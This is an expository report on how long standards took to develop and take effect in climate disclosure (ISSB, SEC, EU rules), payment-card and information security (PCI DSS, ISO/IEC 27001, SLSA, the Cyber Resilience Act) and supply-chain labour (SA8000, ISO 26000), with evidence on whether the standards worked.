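By 2020 a company reporting on climate had at least five private frameworks to choose from. Investors complained that they could not compare the results, and companies complained about overlapping questionnaires. That September the trustees of the IFRS Foundation consulted on whether to set up a sustainability board. In December five of the rival organisations, including GRI and SASB, jointly published a prototype climate standard that combined their material with the TCFD's.

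According to AICPA & CIMA, the trustees set up a Technical Readiness Working Group in March 2021, in keeping with their commitment to build on existing frameworks. Its members came from the IASB, the TCFD, the World Economic Forum and the bodies that were about to merge. London Business School's *Global sustainability standards board announced by IFRS* reports that the trustees published the group's prototypes on 3 November 2021, the day they announced the ISSB at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The prototypes included a draft climate standard, published before the ISSB had any members.

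The mergers followed quickly. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB), which had written its own framework for putting climate information in annual reports, joined the IFRS Foundation on 31 January 2022 and stopped producing guidance, according to CDSB's *IFRS Foundation announces International Sustainability Standards Board*. The Value Reporting Foundation, which by then owned the SASB standards, joined that August. The mergers brought in the staff who knew the older standards and removed the organisations most likely to argue for keeping those standards separate. Because GRI's reports serve a wider public than investors, it signed a cooperation agreement instead of merging.

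The ISSB published exposure drafts of both standards on 31 March 2022. It did not yet have enough members for a quorum, so the chair and vice-chair issued the drafts under a special power in the foundation's constitution. The 120-day comment period drew more than 1,400 responses. The board issued the final standards on 26 June 2023.

IFRS S2 draws heavily on earlier standards. Its four headings are the TCFD's, and the industry metrics that accompany it come from SASB. Companies must disclose their scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions and must normally measure them by the 2004 edition of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The ISSB added obligations and definitions. A company that claims to comply must carry out scenario analysis and state the amount and percentage of its assets or activities that are vulnerable to climate risks. It must also disclose any carbon price it uses in its own decisions and how far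 climate affects executives' pay. An auditor can check these requirements, but IFRS S2 is still a disclosure standard and sets no limit on emissions.

The board relaxed the draft's requirements for the two disclosures that were hardest to measure. The draft would have made the SASB-derived industry metrics compulsory, but the final version only requires companies to consider them. It also gives companies an extra year before they must report scope 3 emissions.

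| Text | Work began | Published | Time taken | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | 1998 | November 2001 | About 3 years | A method for counting emissions |
| GRI Guidelines | September 1997 | 2000 | Under 3 years | A public report on a company's effects |
| SASB standards | 2011 | November 2018 | About 7 years | Metrics for each of 77 industries |
| TCFD recommendations | December 2015 | June 2017 | 18 months | An account of climate as a financial risk |
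| IFRS S1 and S2 | November 2021 | June 2023 | Under 20 months | One set of requirements with defined metrics |

The creation of the TCFD in December 2015 is the best starting point for the recognition lag, because it was the first time an international body with authority over finance had called for common climate disclosures. The SEC's 2010 guidance only explained how its existing rules applied to climate. The ISSB was announced five years and 11 months after the TCFD was created. Drafting took just under 20 months, or 27 counting from the working group of March 2021. The recognition lag and the 20 months of drafting together come to about seven and a half years.

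That is still much less than the 25 years between the start of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and IFRS S2. The 25-year figure overstates the delay, since nobody in 1998 was trying to write a financial disclosure standard. But the shorter figure is a poor basis for predicting how long a body would need with no earlier texts to draw on, and SASB and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol are better guides.

The board has since moved faster still, amending IFRS S2 in December 2025, less than eight months after proposing the changes. Banks and insurers may now leave out some of the scope 3 emissions that are hardest to estimate, such as those connected with derivatives. Companies may also use another measurement method for part of their business if a local regulator requires it. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) reports that the board decided in April 2026 to publish draft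 nature-related requirements by October, drawing on another private task force's work as it had drawn on the TCFD's. The draft would take the form of a practice statement, which companies need not follow unless a government requires it.

The ISSB is also considering changes to six inherited SASB standards for technology and communications companies, which date from 2018, partly because of the spread of AI. In July 2026 its staff advised that the sector needed further work, citing AI, new data governance rules, and the industry's dependence on reliable energy, water and critical minerals.

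### Adoption by governments

Like the IASB, the ISSB cannot require anyone to use its standards. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members regulate markets in 130 jurisdictions, endorsed them in 2023, but each government still had to decide whether to adopt them. Turkey was among the first to do so. It made its version compulsory for larger companies for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2024, an in-force lag of six months that few other countries matched.

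The number of adopters depends on how adoption is defined. The IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions in June 2025, but IPE reported at the same time that only 14 had taken binding decisions to adopt both standards. S&P Global counted 35 that had adopted them, on a voluntary or mandatory basis, as of 22 July 2026, and 11 more that planned to. The slightly lower total a year later probably reflects a different definition.

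Governments have also both loosened and tightened their rules since adopting the standards. Brazil, an early adopter, had made reporting compulsory from January 2026. In June 2026, before any company had published a compulsory report, its securities regulator switched to a "comply or explain" rule, which lets a listed company decline to use the standards if it gives its reasons. In July, South Korea extended its reporting requirement, which starts in 2028, to more listed companies by lowering the asset threshold from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion. It cited the effect of the conflict in the Middle East on energy prices. New Zealand has had its own climate standard since 2023 and now proposes to replace it with a version of IFRS S2 that would not be compulsory until 2033.

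### The SEC climate rule

The SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed its own climate rule on 21 March 2022, ten days before the ISSB's exposure drafts, and approved it on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. The final rule left out scope 3 emissions, which the proposal had included. Larger companies would have had to report scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and have the figures independently checked. Nearly all listed companies would have had to describe their material climate risks and disclose the larger costs of storms, floods and other severe weather.

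The rule never took effect. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026) reports nine petitions in the appeals courts. Some challengers argued that the SEC had exceeded its powers, while environmental groups argued that the rule did too little to protect investors. A court order combined the cases, and the SEC itself suspended the rule on 4 April 2024, less than a month after adopting it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. The court then declined to decide the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it.

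On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw its climate disclosure rules. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency power to prescribe dozens of pages of detailed disclosure on one subject, that the costs outweigh the benefits, and that companies will go on supplying climate information voluntarily where investors want it. Public pension managers disagreed with the last point, arguing that mandatory disclosure provides valuable information they cannot always get otherwise (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The record of voluntary TCFD reporting partly supports them. The SEC's suspension of the rules was still in place when the comment period closed on 3 August 2026.

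California has partly filled the gap. One state law requires large companies to report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 10 November 2026 and scope 3 from 2027. A second law requires reports on climate-related financial risk, but a court injunction has put it on hold, though companies may still publish the reports voluntarily.

### The European cutback

The European Union went furthest and then retreated. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to report under European Sustainability Reporting Standards. EFRAG, the advisory group that had opposed the IASB's emission-rights rule in 2005, drafted the standards, and the European Commission adopted them in July 2023. Under what the EU calls double materiality, a company must report both how sustainability matters affect its finances and how its business affects people and the environment, which combines the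 ISSB's purpose with GRI's.

The first companies reported on the 2024 financial year, and in February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting back the regime. The original law covered any company that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million, or 250 employees. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits the reporting requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. According to XBRL International's *CSRD Revisions and Digital Reporting* (2026), this change released about 85% of the companies previously covered.

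The directive also restricts what reporting companies may ask of their suppliers. A supplier with no more than 1,000 employees can refuse to provide information beyond what a simple voluntary standard covers. The reporting company may then use estimates instead, so its scope 3 figures are likely to rely more on industry averages.

The Commission also shortened the standards themselves. The European Commission's *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026) puts the cut in compulsory data points at over 60% and the expected fall in each company's reporting costs at more than 30%. EFRAG delivered its advice in December 2025, and the Commission adopted the revised text on 3 July 2026. The Parliament and Council had until 4 September to object and did not, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026).

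Lawmakers had very quickly given legal force to the standards written by the EU's private drafters, and companies bore the full cost before anyone had tested the standards at scale. The cutback was arguably as much a political decision about competitiveness as a judgment on the standards themselves. Even so, three years after publication the standard applies to only 15% of the companies it was originally meant to cover, so it has absorbed the risk much less thoroughly than its publication date suggests.

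### Checking the reports

An emissions figure is less useful to investors if nobody checks it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards used in many countries, did not issue a standard for checking greenhouse gas statements until June 2012, more than ten years after the Greenhouse Gas Protocol was published.

The next standard came more quickly. The IAASB approved a project on sustainability reports in general in September 2022, nine months before IFRS S2 was final. It consulted on a draft from August 2023 and published the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000 (ISSA 5000) in November 2024, 26 months after approving the project and 17 months after IFRS S2. Auditors can use ISSA 5000 with the ISSB's standards, the European ones or GRI's, so the IAASB did not have to wait for governments to choose among them. By default,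 it applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Australia brought its own version into force earlier, for the first companies covered by its climate law, whose financial years began in January 2025.

ISSA 5000 covers two levels of checking. In limited assurance, the assurer asks questions, runs some tests and reports whether anything suggests that the figures are wrong. Reasonable assurance requires much more evidence and ends in an opinion on whether the figures are right, as in a financial audit. The EU had planned to move companies from limited to reasonable assurance. Its 2026 directive drops the requirement to adopt reasonable assurance standards, to avoid higher costs, and postpones the deadline for limited assurance standards from October 2026 to July 2027. EU law has required companies to have their reports checked since the first reports, for 2024, but there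 is still no common European standard for doing so.

### Effects on emissions

The best evidence on whether disclosure changes anything comes from older national rules. From 2013, the United Kingdom required its listed companies to publish greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies with similar European ones that had no such duty. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Britain also introduced an extra carbon charge on power stations in 2013, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of disclosure in that sector.

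Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found a similar effect in the United States. Large industrial sites reduced their emissions by 7.9% after the government began publishing emissions data for each site. Tomar attributes much of this to benchmarking, since managers could see for the first time how their plants compared with their competitors'. Benchmarking requires comparable figures for each plant, which narrative reports of the kind the TCFD recommended do not supply.

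Both studies examine mandatory reporting of companies' direct emissions, which are the easiest to measure. They provide little evidence on scope 3 emissions or on whether scenario analysis changes a company's plans. IFRS S2 is too recent for a comparable study, because the first mandatory reports under it, from Turkish companies, appeared only in 2025.

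## Data breaches: payment-card and information-security standards

IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government adopts it, whereas the card networks could impose their standard by contract. They turned Visa's own security programme into a joint standard in a little over five years and made it binding within months. Specialists in general information security could not impose a standard this way, and they took more than ten years to move from a British standard to an international one that auditors could certify companies against. For the security of software products, the European Union passed a law first and then asked for the standards.

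### Card security by contract

In the late 1990s, shops began taking card payments online and storing card numbers on computers that thieves could reach. Visa announced its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999 and started it in 2001, according to the payment processor Worldpay. MasterCard, American Express and Discover each created their own schemes. A shop that accepted several brands therefore had to prove its security several times, which O'Reilly's *PCI DSS* gives as the background to the joint standard.

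The networks released version 1.0 of the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004. Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance* traces its 12 main requirements to Visa's earlier programmes, so the networks mainly had to agree to share a text that Visa had already tested on its own customers. The PCI Security Standards Council took over the standard in September 2006, according to Visa's *Security Standards*.

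The requirements fall into six groups:

| Group | What a company must do |
|---|---|
| Secure network | Install a firewall and replace the passwords that suppliers set |
| Cardholder data | Protect stored card data and encrypt it on public networks |
| Weak points | Run anti-virus software and keep systems patched |
| Access | Give staff only the access they need, under individual log-ins, and lock up equipment |
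| Monitoring | Log who reaches card data and test security regularly |
| Policy | Keep a written security policy for staff |

The payment-card standard is much more specific than a typical management-system standard. One rule forbids shops to keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a payment, because a thief who has them can make a working copy of the card. An assessor can check compliance with that rule by searching the shop's databases.

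Visa enforced its rules on shops through banks, because it had no contract with most of the shops. Its network had 29 million merchants and about 16,600 financial institutions, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing. A shop signs with a bank that processes its card payments, and Visa's rules require that bank to see that the shop complies. If the shop fails, Visa can fine the bank, which can recover the money from the shop or stop handling its payments. Visa therefore had to discipline thousands of banks rather than millions of shops, and few shops could do without card payments.

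The first deadline for merchants was June 2005, an in-force lag of six months. Many missed it. In late 2006 Visa offered $20 million in rewards for early compliance and announced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved its compliance by the following autumn. By the time of the hearing, about 90% of large US merchants had validated their compliance. Large merchants needed an outside assessor, while small ones could certify themselves. Visa also published a list of the processing companies that had passed, and considered this the main reason 80% of American processors had validated.

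The joint project has no clear public start date, so recognition lag and drafting time can only be measured together. From Visa's 1999 announcement, they total between five and six years. Visa's own programme, which needed nobody else's agreement, took about two years from announcement to operation.

### Updating the card standard

New versions followed in September 2006, October 2008 and October 2010, on a planned two-year cycle. At the hearing Yvette Clarke, who chaired the subcommittee, complained that the cycle was too slow when attackers were always ahead, and that every change needed unanimous consent. The cycle then lengthened. Version 3.0 appeared in November 2013 and version 4.0 on 31 March 2022, more than eight years later, with smaller updates between them.

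Version 4.0 came into force in stages. Companies could use the old version until 31 March 2024, and 51 of the 64 new requirements became compulsory only on 31 March 2025. Those 51 include a rule that shops must control the scripts that run on their payment pages and check them for tampering. Thieves had used this kind of tampering in 2018, when they altered code on the website of British Airways and copied customers' card details as they typed them. The rule took effect more than six and a half years after the airline disclosed the theft. The council can warn assessors sooner through bulletins, but bulletins don't add requirements.

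The new version also lets a company meet the stated objective of most requirements by its own method, provided an assessor tests that the method works. This moves PCI DSS some way from a list of prescribed measures towards a performance standard, and makes it rely more on assessors' judgement.

### Certified and breached

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for more than 250,000 American businesses. In late 2007 attackers typed database commands into a web form on its corporate network, and a flaw in the form's code made the server run them. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, reports that the attackers then spent almost six months getting into the separate payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed through. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009.

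Approved assessors had certified Heartland as compliant several times while the flaw was there. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said the assessors missed it even though criminals had already used the same method many times. He said competition and client confidentiality kept the roughly 100 assessment companies from sharing what they learned from attacks. Carr had an interest in spreading the blame, but the dates of the certificates support his claim that the assessors missed the flaw. The supermarket chain Hannaford received its certificate on 28 February 2008, one day after learning that thieves were using card numbers from its network.

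Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach. Its head of fraud control testified that, to Visa's knowledge, no organisation that had fully implemented the standard and kept to it had ever been breached. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels, counted more than 220 sub-requirements within the standard's 12 requirements. Investigators who examine a breached company against that many rules will nearly always find one it had broken, and the company then counts as non-compliant at the time of the breach. Visa's claim may therefore be true, but it does little to help a company judge how safe it is. The council's defence was that an assessment describes a single moment and that a company can fall out of compliance almost immediately afterwards. If so, a certificate is very weak evidence that a company is compliant during the rest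 of the year.

Heartland also exposed a gap in the standard. PCI DSS required encryption on public networks but not on private ones, and the attackers took the data while it was moving inside Heartland's systems. Jones testified that Michaels had been asking for three years to send its transactions to the bank in encrypted form. It was told, among other things, that the change would cost too much or that the retailer should pay for it. Retailers could comment on the standard, but the card networks held the votes, and their own member banks would have had to pay to close the gap. The networks' system for disputed payments also left card data exposed, since shops kept card numbers partly to look up the sales that banks queried.

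Despite the certificates, the breach had cost Heartland more than $32 million by early 2010, according to Bank Systems & Technology, and the company's market value fell by half. Risk Management Magazine's *The Mother of All Data Breaches* (2010) reports that in May 2010 Heartland agreed to fund a settlement of up to $41.4 million with MasterCard. Contractual liability of this size probably does more than the annual assessment to make a processor careful.

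### From BS 7799 to ISO/IEC 27001

Most sensitive information does not involve payment cards, and no network of contracts covers all of it. In the early 1990s, security managers from large British companies, including Shell and BT, worked with the UK's Department of Trade and Industry on a common code of practice. The code came out in September 1993, and the British Standards Institution published it as a national standard, BS 7799, in February 1995.

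BS 7799 was a catalogue of good practice on topics such as passwords, backups and staff screening. It contained only recommendations, so a company could not fail it. A second part, published in February 1998, was a management-system standard that set out the requirements a company had to meet to be certified.

Under this approach, a payroll company that holds the bank details of 20,000 people first decides which parts of the business the system covers and lists the risks, such as a stolen laptop or a dishonest clerk. It then rates how likely and how harmful each risk is, and decides whether to reduce it, insure against it or accept it. It picks measures from the catalogue or elsewhere, and writes down why it left out any of the catalogue's measures. It must then check that the measures work and correct those that don't. The drafter Angelo D'Amato outlines similar steps in a presentation on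 European security rules (D'Amato (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Act and Horizontal Standards*).

The auditor checks that the company went through these steps and acted on the results. The company can leave its laptops unencrypted and still pass if its managers considered the risk of a stolen laptop and accepted it under their own criteria. Its certificate may also cover only one data centre and none of its offices. Under PCI DSS, a shop that broke a specific rule about card data would fail, whatever its managers thought of the risk.

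This flexibility lets one text serve both a hospital and a bank. In principle, it also lets the text cover new risks without a revision, because the company must assess whatever threatens it. But the catalogue of controls still goes out of date. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and the catalogue had no control specifically about cloud services until the 2022 edition.

The two halves of BS 7799 became international standards at different times. ISO and IEC adopted the code of practice as ISO/IEC 17799 in December 2000, through a fast-track procedure in which members vote on an existing text instead of drafting their own. Several national bodies, including the American one, opposed the adoption. An ISO/IEC committee was already publishing its own guidelines on managing IT security, which gave opponents an alternative to the British text. The certifiable half became ISO/IEC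 27001 almost five years later, in October 2005. That was ten years and eight months after BS 7799 was first published, and seven years and eight months after the first version of the certifiable half.

The technical content explains little of this delay, since most of it existed by 1998. Two other causes are more plausible. National bodies had more reason to hesitate over a certifiable standard, which creates a market for audits and puts pressure on companies to buy them, than over a code of practice, which commits nobody. The British text also had to fit with ISO's other management-system standards, and ISO had rewritten the best known, ISO 9001 on quality, in 2000. The British Standards Institution realigned its text with the new ISO 9001 in 2002, and the international version followed in 2005. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, copies the resulting structure.

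The certifiable international standard, ISO/IEC 27001, came about 12 years after the 1993 code. Its in-force lag is unclear because the obligation to comply usually comes from private contracts between a supplier and a large customer. Government purchasing has not always provided a clear date either. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) notes that bidders for government contracts did not need ISO/IEC 27001, and compares it with Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme.

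### Whether the standards reduce breaches

Sokol and Wang (2023) review research on data breaches, including work on threats, disclosure and companies' responses. The effect of adopting a standard is especially hard to isolate because companies choose whether to adopt it.

Certified companies can have fewer breaches even if certification prevents none, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified. Suppose there are 1,000 careful companies, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a year, and 1,000 careless ones, each with a 6% chance. Certification doesn't change either rate, but 80% of the careful companies get certified and only 20% of the careless ones do. The certified group would then have 800 careful companies and 200 careless ones, with 28 expected breaches a year, 46% fewer than the 52 expected in the uncertified group.

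Other biases can make the standards look less effective than they are. Both PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27001 push companies to monitor their systems, so compliant companies may detect intrusions that others never notice. Some companies seek a certificate because they have just been breached. PCI DSS is also hard to evaluate because the card networks imposed it on everyone who handles cards, which leaves few comparable companies outside it.

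Much of the available evidence does not account for these difficulties. PECB, which sells ISO/IEC 27001 certification, published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, whose title is its main claim. About 24,000 companies held the certificate in 2014, a tiny share of the world's businesses. If 2% of the companies large enough to appear on such a list were certified, a list of 20 would have a two-in-three chance of including no certified company, even if certification did nothing to prevent breaches.

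Across 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification, the average share-price reaction was positive and statistically significant. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, or more sales to customers who require a certificate.

The clearest figures on card fraud come from Britain's switch from magnetic stripes to chips and PINs. Clarke told the 2009 hearing that losses on transactions in Britain fell by 67%, from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Banks count fraud losses directly, so the measure does not depend on anyone detecting or admitting a breach. It is only a before-and-after comparison, though, and some of the fraud moved abroad. Between 2006 and 2007, card fraud inside Britain fell by 32%, but total counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46%, because thieves used copied cards in countries that still relied on the stripe.

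PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27001 may still have prevented breaches. Visa argued that PCI DSS had probably prevented many thefts, and a shop that deletes data it does not need leaves less to steal. But the published numbers are not enough to estimate how many breaches either standard prevented, and adoption figures do not measure this.

### SolarWinds and SLSA

A company can secure its own systems and still install a supplier's corrupted software. In December 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had got into SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. The attackers had placed a program on the machine that turned source code into the finished product. The program swapped in a malicious file during that step, so the source code that SolarWinds programmers saw was clean. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update. About 18,000 customers received it,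 and the attackers later broke into a smaller number of them, including US government agencies.

Customers' usual check, the digital signature, did not help because it shows only that the software came from SolarWinds. In May 2021 a US executive order called for new guidelines on software supply-chain security. The following month, Google published Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework based on controls it had used internally for about eight years. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, took over the framework and released version 1.0 in April 2023.

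SLSA relies on provenance, a record of which source code and build system produced a file. Level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a dedicated build service to create and sign it, so that a developer cannot easily fake it on a laptop. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from the signing key. A customer can then reject any file whose record does not match the expected source and builder. This would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, but an attacker who controls the build service might still forge the records.

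The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level, which included having two people review every change. Version 1.0 dropped that level and covered only the build step, leaving the protection of source code to later versions. The narrower scope probably helped the group finish. Version 1.0 came 23 months after the executive order. SLSA has no in-force date because no law requires it. When US agencies began asking suppliers to vouch for their software, they used a government framework instead.

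### The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act made security a condition of selling digital products. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced it in September 2021, the Commission proposed the text a year later, and Parliament and Council adopted it in October 2024. The Act covers almost anything with software in it, from door locks to operating systems. Its requirements are general, such as a secure default configuration, so manufacturers need standards to know what the requirements mean in practice.

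The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), dated 3 February, asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for standards on 41 subjects. Fifteen apply to all products, and the rest to particular types such as browsers, routers and connected toys. The three bodies accepted on 3 April. DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), a project record from the German standards body, shows that work on the first standard, EN 40000-1-2, had already begun on 5 March.

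The committee had a draft ready for public enquiry by 9 October 2025, after seven months. It could draw on earlier European standards for radio equipment and an international series for industrial control systems, and the EU paid for some of the drafting. Comments, revision and voting took another 13 months, and the standard appeared on 18 November 2026 with a vocabulary. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a common framework for managing security from a product's design to its withdrawal.

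Drafting took 20 months from the project's start, or 21 and a half from the request. The recognition lag, counted from von der Leyen's announcement, was almost three and a half years, and passing the law took most of that time. The in-force lag will be just under 13 months, because the act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The EU is less far ahead than the publication date of EN 40000-1-2 suggests. EN 40000-1-2 is a process standard, and a manufacturer demonstrates compliance by documenting its risk assessment and the steps that followed. It does not specify which protections a product must have. According to IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, there are no plans to cite it in the Official Journal, so following it will not bring a presumption of conformity. Among the standards for all products, only the one on handling vulnerabilities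 is currently expected to be cited. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). This requirement took effect before the standard on handling vulnerabilities was available.

The timetable has slipped as well. The first standards were due by 30 August 2026 and most of the product standards by 30 October. In July the Commission proposed two more months, citing "procedural and technical complexities" (European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026)), and in November it granted three. ETSI put 17 draft product standards out for comment in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* reports that several of them would require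 manufacturers to supply a machine-readable list of a product's software components, so that customers can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects anything they own.

The standard that sets security controls for all products has the latest deadline, 30 October 2027. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, CEN-CENELEC had promised harmonised standards at least a year before the law applied. Even if the drafters meet the deadline, manufacturers will have six weeks between the final text and the date their products must comply, so they will have to design from drafts.

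## Labour in supply chains: SA8000, ISO 26000 and ISO 45001

A clothing brand has much the same power over its suppliers as Visa has over shops, since a factory can rarely afford to lose a large customer. For years most brands used that power mainly to ask for audits and certificates. An American non-profit wrote SA8000, a certifiable labour code, for them in little more than a year. ISO spent almost six years on ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility that offers no certificate, and published ISO 45001, on workplace safety, more than 21 years after it first considered such a standard. In Bangladesh, brands and trade unions signed a binding agreement within three weeks of a factory building's collapse in 2013.

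### A code that ordinary auditors could check

In 1992 the activist Jeffrey Ballinger published the pay slip of an Indonesian woman who made Nike shoes for 14 cents an hour. In August 1995 officials freed 72 Thai garment workers from a fenced apartment complex in El Monte, California. The following spring a campaigner told members of Congress that girls in Honduras were sewing a Walmart clothing line named after the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford. In August 1996 President Clinton brought clothing companies, unions and campaigners together and asked them to agree on rules for factories.

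The Council on Economic Priorities, a research group that studied companies' social records, separately created an advisory board in 1996 to write workplace standards, according to *Social Accountability International (SAI) and Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS)* (Ito, Katz and Wegemer, 2014). A new affiliate, now called Social Accountability International (SAI), tested a draft in the United States, Mexico and Honduras and published it as SA8000 in October 1997, according to SAI's *10th Anniversary Report*. Recognition lag and drafting time together came to 14 months, counting from Clinton's meeting.

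The Council could work this fast because it chose its own board and needed no national ballots. It also took its method from ISO 9000, the quality-management series that factories already knew, and Trillium, an investment firm, noted that traditional auditing firms would be able to monitor the code. Much of the code's substance came from the conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions jointly write labour rules for states to ratify.

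SA8000 covers child labour, forced labour, health and safety, union rights, discrimination, discipline, working hours and pay, and it requires companies to have a management system for these issues. Some of its rules specify outcomes, such as a normal working week of no more than 48 hours and wages that cover workers' basic needs with something left over. Where national law, an industry standard and SA8000 deal with the same issue, SAI's *SA8000* (2008) requires the company to follow whichever is most favourable to workers. A factory must therefore keep its normal week to 44 hours where that is the legal limit, and to 48 where the law allows 60.

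A factory that wants an SA8000 certificate hires and pays an accredited auditing firm. The auditors walk through the buildings, compare time cards with the payroll and interview workers away from their managers. They list any breaches for the factory to correct and make follow-up visits while the certificate is valid.

Audits can miss child labour even when everyone is honest. If 5% of a factory's 1,000 workers are under age and auditors interview 30 workers at random, there is about a one-in-five chance that they meet none of the children. The chance is higher if the managers know the date of the audit and tell the children to stay at home. A factory can also keep a second set of time cards to show auditors.

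### What the auditors missed

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Locked exits and barred windows trapped them. About three weeks earlier the factory had received an SA8000 certificate from RINA, an Italian certification company, which relied on a local firm to inspect it. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire in a dispute over extortion money, but the arson does not explain how a factory with so few ways out passed an audit.

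SAI made the rule on exits explicit in the next version of SA8000, the 2014 text. The accompanying *SA8000 Performance Indicator Annex* requires auditors to check that exits are unlocked. A locked exit during working hours counts as a breach of the standard, so auditors can no longer treat it as a matter of judgement. Managers can still avoid detection by unlocking the exits for the day of the visit.

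One factory could be an exception, but *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' compliance with codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, when the supplier was paying for the audit, and when the team was all male, less experienced or less trained. The researchers did not know the true number of violations, so they could not say how many any team had missed, but a factory's score should not depend on who audits it or who pays.

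An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers stronger evidence on how payment affects auditors, though it concerned pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) compared ordinary audits, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor, with a reformed system. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the reformed system reported more accurately, and the plants they visited then cut their pollution. SA8000 auditors work under a system closer to the ordinary one, so the Ali Enterprises certificate probably reflects a weakness in the method as well as one bad inspection.

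### Why ISO 26000 has no certificate

ISO treated labour conditions as one part of social responsibility, alongside the environment, consumer issues and fair trading. Its consumer policy committee reported in 2002 on whether ISO should write a standard. ISO approved a project in January 2005 and published ISO 26000 five years and ten months later, in November 2010. *The ISO Working Group on Social Responsibility*, a March 2007 briefing from the Dutch research organisation SOMO, gave the second half of 2009 as the expected date for the text.

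The ISO 26000 working group was the largest in ISO's history, with about 400 experts from 99 countries. Each national body could send up to six, drawn from industry, government, unions, consumer groups, campaigners and a mixed category that included academics and consultants. Ward (2011), who took part for an environmental institute, recalls in *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* a chaotic first meeting in March 2005, at which more than 200 people argued mostly about procedure. The group agreed on a table of contents six months later. English was the only working language, so many experts from developing countries struggled to follow the discussion or to speak.

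ISO decided against certification for ISO 26000 before the drafters first met. Many industry commentators feared that campaigners would use a corporate responsibility standard against companies. In 2004 an advisory group recommended guidance that no auditor could check a company against. It also proposed covering all organisations, including charities and government departments, instead of only corporations. The 2005 mandate adopted both ideas, ruled out third-party certification and required the drafters to write "should" instead of "shall" throughout.

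Industry representatives kept defending that decision during the drafting. According to SOMO, some opposed any management-system language, even in the chapter on putting the guidance into practice. At a meeting in Sydney in early 2007, the industry representatives collectively tried to delay the work by reopening settled questions.

Industry had allies, however. Adam Greene, who co-chaired the industry group, writes in *USCIB's Adam Greene says that ISO's member organisations are creating further confusion* that most of the stakeholder groups opposed certification and that only the consultants wanted it. Greene had a reason to present industry's view as the general one, but other accounts support his. Rob Steele, ISO's Secretary-General, said in an interview with ISO (2010) that a certifiable version would never have reached consensus because some of the subjects were so sensitive. Governments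 also had reason to be cautious. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, so any ISO text on a matter of public policy can limit what a government may do.

Even as guidance, ISO 26000 narrowly passed the vote on its enquiry draft. Of the 78 votes, 18 were against, and two more would have forced the group to write another draft. The final draft passed comfortably, with 93% in favour, though the United States and India were among the five participating members that voted against.

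*It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (American National Standards Institute, 2010) explains that ISO 26000 contains no requirements for an auditor to check. The standard therefore doesn't codify any labour risk, although thousands of hours of negotiation went into it. But ISO's national members are free to publish variations, and Denmark's DS 26001 turned the guidance into a standard that companies could be audited and certified against. Greene complained that ISO, which exists to prevent a patchwork of national standards, had given its members the material for one.

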